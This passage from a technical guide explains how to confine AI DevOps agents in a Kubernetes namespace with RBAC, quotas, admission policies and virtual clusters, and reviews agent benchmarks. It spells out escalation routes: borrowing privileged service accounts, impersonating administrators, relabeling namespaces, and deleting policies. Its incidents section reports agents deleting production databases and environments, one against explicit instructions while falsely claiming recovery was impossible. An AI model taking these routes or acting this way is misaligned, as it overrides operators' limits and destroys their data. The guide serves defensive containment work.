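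According to the Kubernetes guide, `get` on `nodes/proxy` lets its holder run commands in every pod on the node, although the permission looks read-only. These requests bypass both admission control and the audit log. Monitoring tools have often used this permission to collect metrics. *Kubernetes Security* (Bisi, 2026) reports that a feature stable since v1.36 lets administrators authorize requests to the kubelet individually, so a monitoring agent can get metrics without the other access that `nodes/proxy` grants.

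### What the built-in roles allow

Many administrators use the roles that come with Kubernetes instead of writing their own. The Kubernetes RBAC documentation describes four for people and programs that use the cluster. Their effect depends on the binding:

| Role | Binding | ResourceQuotas | Namespaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| `view` | RoleBinding | Read | Read its own |
| `edit` | RoleBinding | Read | Read its own |
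| `admin` | RoleBinding | Read | Read its own |
| `cluster-admin` | RoleBinding | Change and delete | Change and delete its own |
| `cluster-admin` | ClusterRoleBinding | Change and delete anywhere | Create, change and delete any |

The `admin` role can't change the quota or the Namespace object. An agent with this role can create Roles and RoleBindings, but it can't use them to give itself permission to change the quota. The API server lets a user create a role only if the user already has all the permissions in it, and applies the same test to bindings. The `escalate` and `bind` verbs override these checks, so the agent should have neither.

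In the fourth row, binding `cluster-admin` with a RoleBinding confines the agent to `agent-dev` but lets it change the quota's `requests.cpu` from 8 to 800. An administrator may overlook this because the agent is limited to one namespace. A custom Role with `*` for resources and verbs has the same effect, and it also covers object types added later.

Granting `edit` or `admin` through a ClusterRoleBinding still doesn't allow the agent to change quotas or create namespaces, but it lets the agent deploy in every namespace, including those without a quota.

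The administrator can check the result by asking the API server. If the agent's service account is `dev-agent` in a namespace called `agents`, this command should print `no`:

```
kubectl auth can-i update resourcequotas -n agent-dev \
  --as=system:serviceaccount:agents:dev-agent
```

The check is worth repeating for `delete resourcequotas`, `create namespaces` and `create pods -n default`. The agent also shouldn't be able to update `resourcequotas/status`, because false figures there would allow pods beyond the quota until the next recount.

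### Service accounts the agent can borrow

Even if all these checks print `no`, the agent may still have a way to change the quota through another service account. Anyone who can create pods in a namespace can run them as any service account there, and the pod then has that account's permissions. The RBAC documentation warns about this for `edit`, but it also applies to a custom Role that allows only Deployments.

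Suppose somebody installed a deployment tool in `agent-dev`, and its service account, `deployer`, is still bound to `cluster-admin`. If the agent copies a manifest with `serviceAccountName: deployer` and creates a pod from it, any program in that pod can raise the quota or create namespaces.

The simplest remedy is to keep every account with more rights than the agent out of `agent-dev`. The agent's own account should live elsewhere too, so that the programs it deploys can't use it. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy for pods in the namespace can enforce this by allowing only the default account, to which the administrator grants no permissions:

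```
object.spec.serviceAccountName == "default"
```

The `impersonate` verb is a more direct way to borrow an identity. A tool server that sends impersonation headers needs this verb, so its role should list the users it may impersonate by name. Without the list, a user of the tool server might be able to act as an administrator. Constrained impersonation, which also limits the actions allowed under the borrowed identity, has been in beta since v1.36. Bisi notes that the feature's tracking issue is now labeled as neglected.

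### A policy that protects the quota

The Kubernetes documentation advises administrators to restrict who can update or delete a ResourceQuota, for example with a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy. RBAC should already prevent the agent from doing so, but the policy still applies if somebody grants the agent too much by mistake:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
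metadata:
  name: protect-quotas
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["UPDATE", "DELETE"]
      resources: ["resourcequotas", "limitranges"]
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      'platform-admins' in request.userInfo.groups ||
      request.userInfo.username in [
        'system:serviceaccount:kube-system:namespace-controller',
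        'system:kube-controller-manager']
    message: "Only platform administrators may change quotas and limit ranges"
```

The policy has no effect without a ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding. The two usernames belong to the controller that empties a namespace when somebody deletes it. The controller uses one or the other depending on how the administrator started the controller manager. Without the exception for these usernames, the policy would stop the controller from deleting the quota, and the namespace would never finish deleting.

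That exception also lets anyone who can delete the namespace remove its quota. A similar policy can allow only administrators to delete namespaces. It should also cover label updates, because a label sets the Pod Security level and many policy bindings select namespaces by label. An agent that can change the labels on `agent-dev` may therefore exempt itself from a policy. Bindings that select the namespace by `kubernetes.io/metadata.name` avoid this problem, because the API server sets that label.

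If the agent works through Git, the policy checks the deployment system's account. That account may well belong to `platform-admins`, in which case a merged pull request can raise the quota. The administrator should keep the quota in a repository that the agent can't change, and use Argo CD's project settings to reject ResourceQuotas and LimitRanges from the agent's repository.

### Admission rules on the API server's disk

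Kubernetes doesn't apply admission policies stored in the cluster to requests that change admission policies, because a faulty policy could then block requests to fix it. An identity with enough rights can therefore delete `protect-quotas` and then raise the quota.

The file-based admission rules that reached beta in v1.37 close this gap. To use them, the administrator edits the admission configuration file, which also holds `limitedResources`, and sets `staticManifestsDir` for the ValidatingAdmissionPolicy plugin to the full path of a directory.

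To move `protect-quotas` there, the administrator puts the policy and its binding into one file and adds the suffix `.static.k8s.io` to both names. According to Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control*, the API server doesn't show these rules through its API and evaluates them before the policies stored in the cluster.

File-based rules can also cover admission policies. The Kubernetes announcement of the alpha version includes a rule that blocks changes to any policy, binding or webhook configuration with the label `platform.example.com/protected: "true"`. Both the policy and its binding need the label, because deleting the binding turns the policy off.

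The files take some work to maintain:

- Each API server reads its own copy, and Kubernetes doesn't synchronize them. A metric shows a hash of the loaded rules, so the administrator can compare servers.
- An invalid file prevents the API server from starting. If somebody introduces the error while the server is running, it keeps the previous rules and logs the failure.
- The rules can't read parameters from ConfigMaps or other objects, so names and numbers have to be in the file.
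- Before a downgrade to a version without the feature, the administrator has to remove the setting, or the API server won't start.

Kubernetes' *KEP-5793*, the design proposal, calls the feature a hard backstop against administrative errors. That is a fair description, but it is a weaker one against an agent with full `cluster-admin` rights. The role includes the `impersonate` verb, so its holder can take on the group `platform-admins` and pass the check in `protect-quotas`. A file-based rule without exceptions avoids this. The following one covers updates and deletions of `agent-quota` and caps its CPU entry at 8 for everybody:

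```
request.operation == "UPDATE" &&
"requests.cpu" in object.spec.hard &&
quantity(object.spec.hard["requests.cpu"]).compareTo(quantity("8")) <= 0
```

The administrator then has to edit the file to raise the cap or delete the namespace. But a `cluster-admin` agent could still deploy outside `agent-dev`, so file-based rules can't replace narrow permissions. The rules are most useful when a permission is slightly too broad or somebody deletes a policy by accident.

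### Controllers that act for the agent

A Kubernetes operator is a controller that manages an application through custom resources. A user creates a short object such as a `Database`, and the operator creates the resources needed to run it, using its own service account. This is convenient for an agent, but some of those resources may fall outside the agent's quota.

Suppose the agent creates this object:

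```yaml
apiVersion: example.com/v1
kind: Database
metadata:
  name: test-1
  namespace: agent-dev
spec:
  size: xlarge
```

What counts toward the quota depends on where the operator creates the database:

| The operator creates | What the `agent-dev` quota counts |
|---|---|
| Pods in `agent-dev` | The pods, with their CPU and memory |
| Pods in a namespace called `databases` | None of the pods |
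| A database at the cloud provider | None of the database's cost |

If the provider charges $4 an hour for an `xlarge` database, five of them cost $1,280 over a 64-hour weekend, even though the agent's CPU usage stays at zero. The quota entry `count/databases.example.com: "1"` limits the number of databases, and a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy with the rule `object.spec.size == "small"` limits their size. If the agent doesn't need databases, its Role should not grant access to them.

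That last remedy is less reliable with the built-in roles. An installation package can add permissions for its custom resources to `edit` and `admin` by labeling a ClusterRole. An agent with `edit` may gain the right to order cloud databases when somebody installs an operator. A custom Role with a fixed list of object types doesn't gain permissions this way.

Operators can also act in the wrong namespace. Some custom resources let the user who creates them name an object in another namespace, and the operator uses that object without checking that the user has access to it. *Breaking the Bulkhead* (2025), a large-scale study of this flaw, found more than 14% of operators potentially vulnerable. By the time of submission, developers had confirmed eight of the reports, and seven had received CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for security flaws. The 14% figure is less certain because it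 includes operators with no confirmed attack.

The damage depends on the operator's permissions, which are often broader than necessary. In *OperTraitors*, Yakim (2026) describes developers who grant operators wildcard permissions to make installation go smoothly. Yakim's tool compares what an operator is supposed to do with what its account may do, and it helped find a serious flaw in IBM's Turbonomic. Yakim expects the problem to grow as AI agents take over the work of operators. The administrator can reduce the problem by installing operators that watch only selected namespaces and by removing permissions the operators don't use.

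Built-in controllers can also fail. Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending September 27, 2026* (2026) reports one such flaw, CVE-2026-2270, which let a user with rights in one namespace cause a pod to appear in another. That month's patch releases fixed it.

Kubernetes' *Reconciling the Past* (2026) explains that users who can write Endpoints or EndpointSlices, the objects that list a Service's addresses, can direct a load balancer to programs in other namespaces. The project leaves this possible because many networking tools depend on it, and recommends restricting write access instead. In clusters created since v1.22, the built-in `edit` and `admin` roles don't include that access, but in older clusters they may still include it after an upgrade.

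### One quota for several namespaces

Standard Kubernetes can't cap the total of several namespaces. OpenShift can, with an object called ClusterResourceQuota. It selects namespaces by label or annotation and adds up their usage:

```yaml
apiVersion: quota.openshift.io/v1
kind: ClusterResourceQuota
metadata:
  name: dev-agent-total
spec:
  selector:
    labels:
      matchLabels:
        example.com/owner: dev-agent
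  quota:
    hard:
      requests.cpu: "8"
      requests.memory: 32Gi
      pods: "20"
```

The agent can now spread its pods over any number of namespaces, but it can't run more than 20 in total. This limit holds only if every namespace the agent uses has the label and the agent can't remove it. An OpenShift project template can add the label to namespaces that users request as projects, but not to those created directly through the namespace API. Red Hat advises against selecting more than 100 namespaces with one such quota, because each new pod then requires an update to the same record, which causes contention.

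Capsule, an open-source tool for sharing clusters, offers something similar elsewhere. The administrator defines a Tenant object that groups one user's or agent's namespaces. That user or agent can create namespaces up to a fixed number, which solves the problem of the 25 namespaces, and Capsule gives each one the quotas and limit ranges set in the Tenant object. Capsule can also limit total usage across the tenant. Its controller does this by adjusting the ordinary quotas as usage changes, so pods created in several namespaces at once may briefly exceed the total.

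Capsule relies on webhooks to keep tenants from taking over other namespaces. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-30963* (2026) reports that before version 0.13.0, the webhook that checked changes to a namespace did not cover its `status` and `finalize` subresources, through which a user with the right permission could make the same changes. Administrators' own namespace policies can have the same gap, so they should list these subresources too.

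### Virtual clusters

An agent that develops operators has to create CustomResourceDefinitions, webhooks and cluster-wide roles, which a namespaced Role cannot allow. A virtual cluster gives the agent its own API server, which runs as a pod in a namespace of the real cluster (the host). vCluster is a widely used open-source implementation.

The agent can be `cluster-admin` in the virtual cluster without any rights on the host. It can create ten namespaces and delete every policy in them. When it creates a pod, a program called the syncer copies the pod into the host namespace, where the host's scheduler places it. If that namespace is `agent-dev`, its quota counts the pods from all ten virtual namespaces. The LimitRange and the rules on priorities and node pools apply to those pods too.

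The virtual control plane uses part of the quota. With one pod for the API server and another for DNS, 18 of the 20 pods remain for the agent's work. Each virtual cluster also needs upgrades and backups.

The virtual API server accepts a pod that would exceed the quota because the quota is on the host cluster. The host then refuses the copy, and the agent's pod stays pending with an event that contains the host's message. An agent that doesn't read the event may assume the cluster is short of machines.

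The syncer's settings determine how well a virtual cluster contains an agent. If the administrator lets the syncer copy PersistentVolumes or PriorityClasses to the host, the agent can again create cluster-scoped objects there. Some products can also attach machines directly to a virtual cluster, and the host's quota doesn't count pods on those machines. The agent's pods usually share nodes with other teams' pods, so an attack on a node's kernel could still reach those teams' pods.

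### Separate clusters

A separate cluster removes these shared parts. Even with every permission in that cluster, the agent can't evict another team's pod or fill another team's database. If the cluster is in its own cloud account, it also has its own spending alerts and account quotas.

A ResourceQuota doesn't limit cost by itself. An agent with `cluster-admin` rights can delete every ResourceQuota and create Karpenter NodePools with no limits set. Cost caps therefore have to be set outside the cluster, in the cloud account or in node pool maximums that the agent's credentials can't change.

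Large cloud providers have commonly charged about $0.10 an hour for a managed control plane, or $72 over 30 days. The machines usually cost more, since even an idle cluster needs at least one or two for its own components. Somebody also has to upgrade the cluster and install monitoring in it. A separate cluster is hard to justify for one agent that deploys web services, but it makes more sense for an agent that tests Kubernetes upgrades or node software.

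For an agent that works in one existing namespace, a narrow Role and the `protect-quotas` policy are the best place to start, because they need no additional software. The other remedies become worthwhile as the agent needs more freedom:

| Remedy | What it bounds | Cost of running it | On managed services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespaced roles | Where the agent can act, and on which objects | Regular review of bindings | Yes |
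| ValidatingAdmissionPolicy | Changes to quotas, names of new namespaces | Low, as it is built in | Yes, from v1.30 |
| File-based rules | The same, and changes to the policies themselves | Identical files on every API server | Only if the provider offers them |
| Quota template | The size of each new namespace, but not their number | A policy engine to patch, or a Git pipeline | Yes |
| ClusterResourceQuota | The total across selected namespaces | Low, apart from keeping labels correct | Only on managed OpenShift |
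| Capsule | The number of namespaces and their total | A controller and webhooks to patch | Yes |
| Virtual cluster | All its pods together, through the host quota | One small control plane per agent | Yes |
| Separate cluster | Effects on other teams, but not cost | A control plane, machines and upgrades | Yes |

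## How agents behave at the limits, and what incidents and tests show

An agent with narrow permissions can still do damage in its own namespace, and a full quota may even prompt such damage, for example if the agent deletes one program to make room for another. The value of a cap therefore depends partly on what the agent sees when it reaches the cap and what it tries next.

### What an agent sees at a cap

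| Action | Immediate response | Where the reason appears |
|---|---|---|
| Create a pod over the quota | 403 | In the response |
| Create a volume claim or load balancer over the quota | 403 | In the response |
| Create or enlarge a Deployment whose pods exceed the quota | Success | The ReplicaSet's events and the Deployment's status |
| Create a Job whose pods exceed the quota | Success | The Job's events |
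| Create a pod that fits the quota but no machine | Success | The pod's events |

A Deployment that succeeds without all its pods, as described earlier, is the most misleading case. If eight of the twelve web pods are running, its status shows the problem:

```yaml
status:
  replicas: 8
  readyReplicas: 8
  unavailableReplicas: 4
  conditions:
  - type: ReplicaFailure
    status: "True"
    reason: FailedCreate
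    message: 'pods "web-..." is forbidden: exceeded quota: agent-quota, ...'
```

The administrator can instruct the agent to read this condition after every deployment and to compare `readyReplicas` with the number it asked for.

### What an agent can do next

| Response | Effect in `agent-dev` |
|---|---|
| Shrink the request | More pods fit, but each may be too small |
| Report the missing pods or ask for more quota | A person decides, and the service stays short of pods until then |
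| Send the same request again | None, because the controller already retries |
| Remove other workloads | Frees quota quickly, but stops whatever they were doing |
| Raise the quota | Works only if the agent's permissions are too broad |

Published tests document only some of these behaviors. *Simplifying Root Cause Analysis in Kubernetes with StateGraph and LLM* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a language model investigates a refused pod. The model correctly finds that the namespace has reached its quota of 50 pods and recommends a `kubectl patch` command to change the quota. The system only writes a report, but an agent might run the command. The advice is reasonable given what the model knows, since a ResourceQuota doesn't show whether its cap is deliberate or an oversight. An annotation that names the person to ask would help a cooperative agent, and the `protect-quotas`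 policy stops other agents from changing the quota.

The tests described here include no reports of an agent shrinking its request to fit a quota. In *SREGym*, a benchmark by Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), agents sometimes raised limits instead. In one problem, the benchmark removed an environment variable from a website's frontend. An agent called Stratus never inspected the frontend. It raised a low memory limit on another program, which left the fault in place. If an agent in `agent-dev` mistakenly doubled the memory limits of eight web pods to 8 GiB each, the quota and the LimitRange would both allow it. The pods would then use up all 64 GiB of `limits.memory`, and no other pod could start.

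An agent may also respond to a refusal by trying a different fix. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai et al., 2026) describes a run in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had to repair a program with a wrong image tag. Two configuration changes didn't help, and the benchmark's policy layer refused a third. Claude Code then found the right fix, a rollback, but too late for it to count. This is a single run, and the refusal didn't come from a quota.

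These tests include no reported case of an agent deleting workloads to free quota, but the risk is plausible because deletion is often the fastest way to start the missing pods. Suppose `agent-dev` also runs a Deployment called `reports` with two pods of 1 core each, so only six web pods fit. If the agent decides that `reports` looks unused and deletes it, two more web pods start within minutes, and the agent may take this as success. In a namespace shared with people, the agent would have deleted somebody's program to make room for pods that exceeded the quota.

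### Repair tests on live clusters

Several benchmarks test agents on site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping running services available. They inject a fault into a cluster and check whether the agent finds and repairs it. Two of the earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, consist mostly of single faults in applications. Clark and colleagues include 34 problems from these two in a newer benchmark, SREGym, and the best agent repaired 83% of them. The scores should be read with some caution, because a loop that only restarts pods can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without removing the defect.

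SREGym has 90 problems on live clusters, and its agents can run any `kubectl` command. Each agent attempted each problem three times, with these results when the benchmark added no unrelated disturbances:

| Agent | Model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% |
| Stratus | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% |
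| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% |
| Stratus | Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% |

Stronger models have come out since, so current agents would probably score higher.

A few SREGym problems combine an application fault, such as a setting that makes the application retry failed requests too aggressively, with a resource quota or limit that leaves it too little CPU or memory. A brief disturbance then pushes the application into a slow state from which it doesn't recover. The quota or limit causes no error message, so an agent finds it only by inspecting the configuration. The agents reliably found the application fault but almost never the resource constraint. None identified how the two interacted, including Codex, which found the constraint in one run but blamed it for the whole failure and dismissed the application fault.

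This matters for `agent-dev` because agents can misdiagnose problems caused by a quota that is too tight. In one run, an agent facing such a problem blamed a network delay that didn't exist. The agent needs permission to read quotas and LimitRanges, and its instructions should also tell it to check them whenever a service is slow.

The intended solution to these problems is to remove the constraint and restart the application. That is sensible if the constraint is a fault, but an administrator wouldn't want an agent to remove a spending cap. Clark and colleagues hope to turn SREGym into a training environment, but training on these problems in their present form could teach agents to treat quotas as obstacles. It would be useful to add problems in which the quota is intentional and the right response is to report it.

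SREGym measures success, time and tokens, but not the damage an agent causes while working. The closest figure to a measure of damage is the share of the agents' write commands that were `kubectl delete`, which was between 5% and 11%. Some of these deletions may be harmless, such as when an agent removes a test pod it created.

### A test that measures harmful changes

SRE-Marathon comes closer to measuring harm. Tian and colleagues run an application for 90 minutes and inject about sixty faults in the first hour, so that about six are usually active at once. Every two minutes the agent gets the list of alerts and can restart, scale, reconfigure or roll back programs. The test compares service quality with that of a run in which nobody intervenes. It also counts the agent's changes to programs that the incident didn't affect.

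| Method | Model | Service degradation (no intervention = 100%) | Changes outside the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls | Kimi K2.5 | 86.9% | 21.7% |
| ReAct | GPT-5.6 Luna | 100.8% | 34.9% |
| Codex | Kimi K2.5 | 131.7% | 17.1% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.6% | 10.4% |
| Claude Code | Kimi K2.5 | 103.1% | 0% |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.7% | 0% |
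| Fixed rules without a language model | – | 111.0% | 2.8% |

Codex left users worse off than if it had done nothing when it ran on Kimi K2.5, but it helped when it ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each result is an average of runs on only three applications, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The fixed rules also made things worse, so this kind of harm isn't specific to language models.

The benchmark also forbids some operations, such as deleting its namespace, and no agent attempted one. The harm came from permitted actions that were wrong or aimed at the wrong program. A quota would block few of these, because they add little or nothing to the namespace's total resource use.

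The agents also made few changes to the cluster. As faults accumulated, ReAct with Kimi K2.5 went from about 4 incident reports per invocation to more than 35, but no method averaged more than 5.3 changes per invocation in any ten-minute period. No method fixed more than 2.4% of faults while they were active. These agents were far more likely to do too little than to start hundreds of pods. That is some evidence against runaway scaling as the typical failure, though the benchmark's limits on actions per invocation may have helped keep the number of changes low.

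### Can agents recognize a full quota?

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers quota faults most directly. The researchers created faults in a real cluster, recorded the output of diagnostic tools, and replayed it to agents built on eleven models. In five of the 57 fault types, a namespace exceeds its quota for CPU, memory, pods, Services or storage. These five types and missing service accounts together make up 58 of the 754 cases.

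The study doesn't report a separate score for quota faults. It rates them as medium difficulty, along with routing faults and failures of cluster components, so quota faults are less than a third of that group. For medium faults, the share of cases with the right component and fault type was:

| Model | Online Boutique (11 services) | Train Ticket (41 services) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67% | 89% |
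| GLM-5.1 | 73% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72% | 61% |

Agents often gave correct answers based on little evidence. GPT-5 collected all the evidence the benchmark requires in only 18% of medium cases on Online Boutique and 24% on Train Ticket. Wang and colleagues examined 100 correct diagnoses that three models had reached with incomplete evidence. In 73 of them, the model had stopped at a telling log line or event without checking the configuration behind it. With a quota refusal, an agent could similarly read "exceeded quota" and never check whether the pods are unnecessarily large.

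Since the agents could only read, the benchmark doesn't show what they would have done about the quota.

### Limits on single actions

Some systems limit how much an agent can change at once. In *ARBITER* (2026), the agent can't change the cluster directly, so it submits a proposed action to a validator. The validator checks the increase in replicas, CPU and memory, and the number of evicted pods, against a budget. In a replay of 78 recorded agent outputs, it allowed 77 and refused one for requesting too many replicas.

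One refusal is too few to tell how often agents overreach. The design complements a quota. A quota would stop an agent from adding twenty replicas in ten steps, which a budget of two extra replicas per action allows. A limit on evictions restricts disruption that leaves the namespace's total unchanged, which a quota can't do.

None of these studies compares an agent's behavior on the same tasks with and without a namespace quota, so none isolates the quota's effect. An administrator could run this comparison in a test cluster and record completed tasks, peak requests, machine-hours and deleted objects in both conditions. The deletion counts would show whether the quota leads agents to delete objects to free up space. *TriFleetRCA* (2026), a test of fault diagnosis, already records whether the model's answer recommends deleting the namespace.

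### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

The best-known incidents involve deletion. None of the following took place in a Kubernetes namespace with a quota, but a quota probably would not have prevented them, because quotas don't restrict deletion.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a production database even though he had told it to make no changes. Lemkin later recovered the data, although the agent had said this was impossible. A resource quota would not have prevented the deletion, because quotas limit total resource use and object counts, and deleting a database increases neither. Replit addressed the cause by separating development databases from production ones.

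The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS cost-reporting service in December 2025. According to the report, Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon disputes that AI was at fault and blames access controls that gave an engineer broader permissions than intended. On either account, a quota would have allowed both the deletion and a replacement of the same size. Amazon has since required peer review for production access.

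Also in early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, described how Claude Code destroyed the site's production infrastructure, including its database. Grigorev was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a file recording what exists. That file was missing at first, so Terraform began to create duplicates. While cleaning up, the agent restored an old copy of the file and ran `terraform destroy` on everything it listed. A namespace quota would not have prevented the duplicates or the deletion, because the resources belonged to a cloud account. A similar cap in the cloud account might have limited the duplicates, but not the deletion.

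Quotas also can't detect harmful faults in code, since a program with a serious bug can run within a limit of 8 cores. Clark and colleagues cite a March 2026 Business Insider report that Amazon tightened its code controls after outages, one of them caused by AI.

Overspending is the one kind of incident that a cap naturally remedies, but the cap has to cover the right resource. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogs 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets. A ResourceQuota doesn't count model tokens, which the model's provider bills separately, so an agent can run up a large bill while its namespace is almost empty.

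### Preventing deletion and scaling to zero

Deleting objects lowers the namespace's total, so a quota doesn't prevent it and the administrator needs other controls. The simplest is to leave the verbs `delete` and `deletecollection` out of the agent's Role. This doesn't fully protect a Deployment, because an agent that can update it can still set its replicas to zero or point it at an image that doesn't exist.

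The admission policy by Podala Narasimha forbids scaling to zero with a rule that accepts any object without a `replicas` value. An administrator who copies it should test it with `kubectl scale --replicas=0`. That command goes through the `scale` subresource, where Kubernetes can leave out a value of zero, so the rule may let the change pass. A stricter expression for creations and updates requires the value to be present:

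```
has(object.spec.replicas) && object.spec.replicas > 0
```

This doesn't block ordinary Deployments that omit the field, because Kubernetes fills in the default of one replica before admission.

The same policy covers Deployments and StatefulSets. A StatefulSet is similar to a Deployment but is meant for programs that need stable names and storage. The policy doesn't cover volume claims, whose deletion usually does the most lasting harm. The risk is greater if the agent is kept away from StorageClasses with the `Retain` policy, as advised earlier, because its disks are then deleted along with their claims. If any of the data matters, the agent's Role shouldn't allow it to delete claims, and backups should be kept where its credentials can't reach them. Somebody else then has to remove the agent's idle disks before they fill the storage quota.

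### How much write access should an agent have?

The incidents support the case for read-only agents. In June 2026, the CNCF, which hosts the Kubernetes project, published a walkthrough of one. The agent's service account can only get and list pods, logs, events, Deployments and a few other objects. The article argues that the agent "is allowed to be wrong because being wrong has no consequences", and recommends adding permissions one verb at a time, each with its own review.

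That overstates the case a little, since a person may follow the agent's bad advice. Reading is also risky because logs and ConfigMaps sometimes contain passwords. The example runs a small model inside the cluster to avoid sending them to an outside provider. The agent's role lacks access to `resourcequotas` and `limitranges`, which makes quota problems harder to diagnose. The agent also receives only the last ten events in a namespace, so it may miss the refusal if the namespace is busy.

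The main drawback of read-only access is that a person has to make every change. Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini (2025) object in *KubeIntellect* that most existing tools only observe, while scaling, reconfiguring and evicting are central to daily cluster management. Their system supports the full range of Kubernetes operations, including deletion, and asks the user for clarification or approval when a request is ambiguous. They report 100% reliability across 200 plain-language requests, but this figure doesn't show how often a completed request was a mistake.

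Pull requests are a compromise. Podala Narasimha prefers this route for production and grades the agent's freedom by environment:

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a pull request or dry run | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person merges |
| Change an object directly | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | Needs approval |
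| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

Faults in SRE-Marathon lasted between four and twelve minutes, so a ten-minute review would have come too late for many of them. Real incidents often last longer, but a delay at night could still be expensive. Podala Narasimha also warns of approval fatigue, where people who see too many requests stop reading them carefully. The study proposes counting the approvals per incident and timing them, but has no figures yet.

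A reviewer can also miss a quota problem, because a pull request for twelve replicas looks the same whether or not they fit within the quota. An automatic check would catch this before review by multiplying the number of replicas by pod size and comparing the result with the remaining quota.

Direct writes inside a capped namespace are faster, and they fit the "Development" column of the table. A quota helps most here because nobody reviews a change before it takes effect. The quota limits the resources a wrong change can reserve, but everything already in the namespace is still at risk. Direct writes therefore suit a namespace like `agent-dev`, as long as it contains only programs and data that somebody can recreate.

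For production, the evidence favors having agents submit pull requests for now. Agents in the 2026 tests often changed the wrong program, and a quota wouldn't have stopped them. An administrator who needs faster repairs can let agents take a few specific actions directly, such as rolling back to the previous version, and keep review for the rest.

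## A complete configuration for one agent namespace

This configuration lets an agent write directly to `agent-dev` and nowhere else. It assumes a v1.37 cluster with a node pool called `agent`, made up of three of the $0.20 machines from the earlier examples. Each machine has the label `example.com/pool: agent` and the taint `example.com/agent`. The administrator applies the objects in the order below and creates the agent's RoleBinding last, so the agent can't act before its limits are in force.

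The pool should have a fixed size, because Cluster Autoscaler ignores pods in `agent-low`. An administrator who wants the pool to shrink to zero can instead give the class a value of −10, which still ranks its pods below ordinary ones.

### Namespaces, quota and default sizes

The agent's own account lives in a second namespace, `agents`:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Namespace
metadata:
  name: agents
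---
apiVersion: v1
kind: Namespace
metadata:
  name: agent-dev
  labels:
    pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce: baseline
```

The label blocks privileged pods, `hostPath` volumes and pods that reserve a port on their machine. In the quota, the comment on each line gives what that line prevents:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: ResourceQuota
metadata:
  name: agent-quota
  namespace: agent-dev
  annotations:
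    example.com/contact: "platform team; caps are deliberate"
spec:
  hard:
    requests.cpu: "8"        # reserving more than 8 cores
    requests.memory: 32Gi    # reserving more than 32 GiB
    limits.cpu: "16"         # tiny requests with huge CPU limits
    limits.memory: 64Gi      # tiny requests with huge memory limits
    limits.ephemeral-storage: 50Gi  # filling the machines' disks
    pods: "20"               # hundreds of very small pods
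    count/pods: "100"        # finished pods filling the database
    count/jobs.batch: "30"   # a schedule that creates Jobs forever
    count/configmaps: "50"   # thousands of configuration objects
    count/limitranges: "1"   # a second, conflicting set of defaults
    requests.storage: 200Gi  # more than 200 GiB of disks
    persistentvolumeclaims: "10"    # many disks below the billed minimum
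    requests.example.com/gpu: "0"   # GPUs by resource name
    requests.deviceclass.resource.kubernetes.io/examplegpu: "0"  # GPUs by automatic name
    examplegpu.deviceclass.resource.k8s.io/devices: "0"  # GPUs through DRA
    count/resourceclaims.resource.k8s.io: "0"  # device classes added later
    services.loadbalancers: "0"     # billed load balancers
    services.nodeports: "0"         # open ports on every machine
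    count/ingresses.networking.k8s.io: "0"  # load balancers through an Ingress
```

The administrator has to add entries for names specific to the cluster, such as those of a second GPU vendor or an expensive StorageClass. The scoped quotas `only-agent-low` and `no-cross-namespace-affinity` from the section on priorities also belong here, unchanged.

The LimitRange is the earlier one with local disk space added:

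```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: LimitRange
metadata:
  name: agent-sizes
  namespace: agent-dev
spec:
  limits:
  - type: Container
    # refusals and uncounted disk use when a manifest has no sizes
    defaultRequest: {cpu: 250m, memory: 512Mi, ephemeral-storage: 1Gi}
    default: {cpu: 500m, memory: 1Gi, ephemeral-storage: 2Gi}
    min: {cpu: 50m, memory: 64Mi}         # containers too small to work
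    max: {cpu: "2", memory: 8Gi, ephemeral-storage: 4Gi}  # one container taking the quota
    maxLimitRequestRatio: {cpu: "4"}      # bursting far above the request
  - type: Pod
    max: {cpu: "4", memory: 16Gi}         # one pod taking the quota
  - type: PersistentVolumeClaim
    min: {storage: 10Gi}                  # disks below the billed minimum
    max: {storage: 50Gi}                  # one disk taking the quota
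```

In an empty namespace the quota can come first, but in one with running programs the LimitRange should. Before going on, a setup script should wait until the caps are in force:

```
kubectl wait resourcequota/agent-quota -n agent-dev \
  --for=jsonpath='{.status.hard.pods}'=20 --timeout=60s
```

### Priority class and permissions

```yaml
apiVersion: scheduling.k8s.io/v1
kind: PriorityClass
metadata:
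  name: agent-low
value: -1000               # outranking other teams' pods
preemptionPolicy: Never    # evicting any pod to make room
description: "For pods that DevOps agents create."
---
apiVersion: v1
kind: ServiceAccount
metadata:
  name: dev-agent          # acting under a person's name
  namespace: agents        # lending this account to the agent's own pods
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
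kind: Role
metadata:
  name: dev-agent
  namespace: agent-dev     # acting in any other namespace
rules:
- apiGroups: ["", "apps", "batch"]
  resources: ["deployments", "deployments/scale", "jobs", "services",
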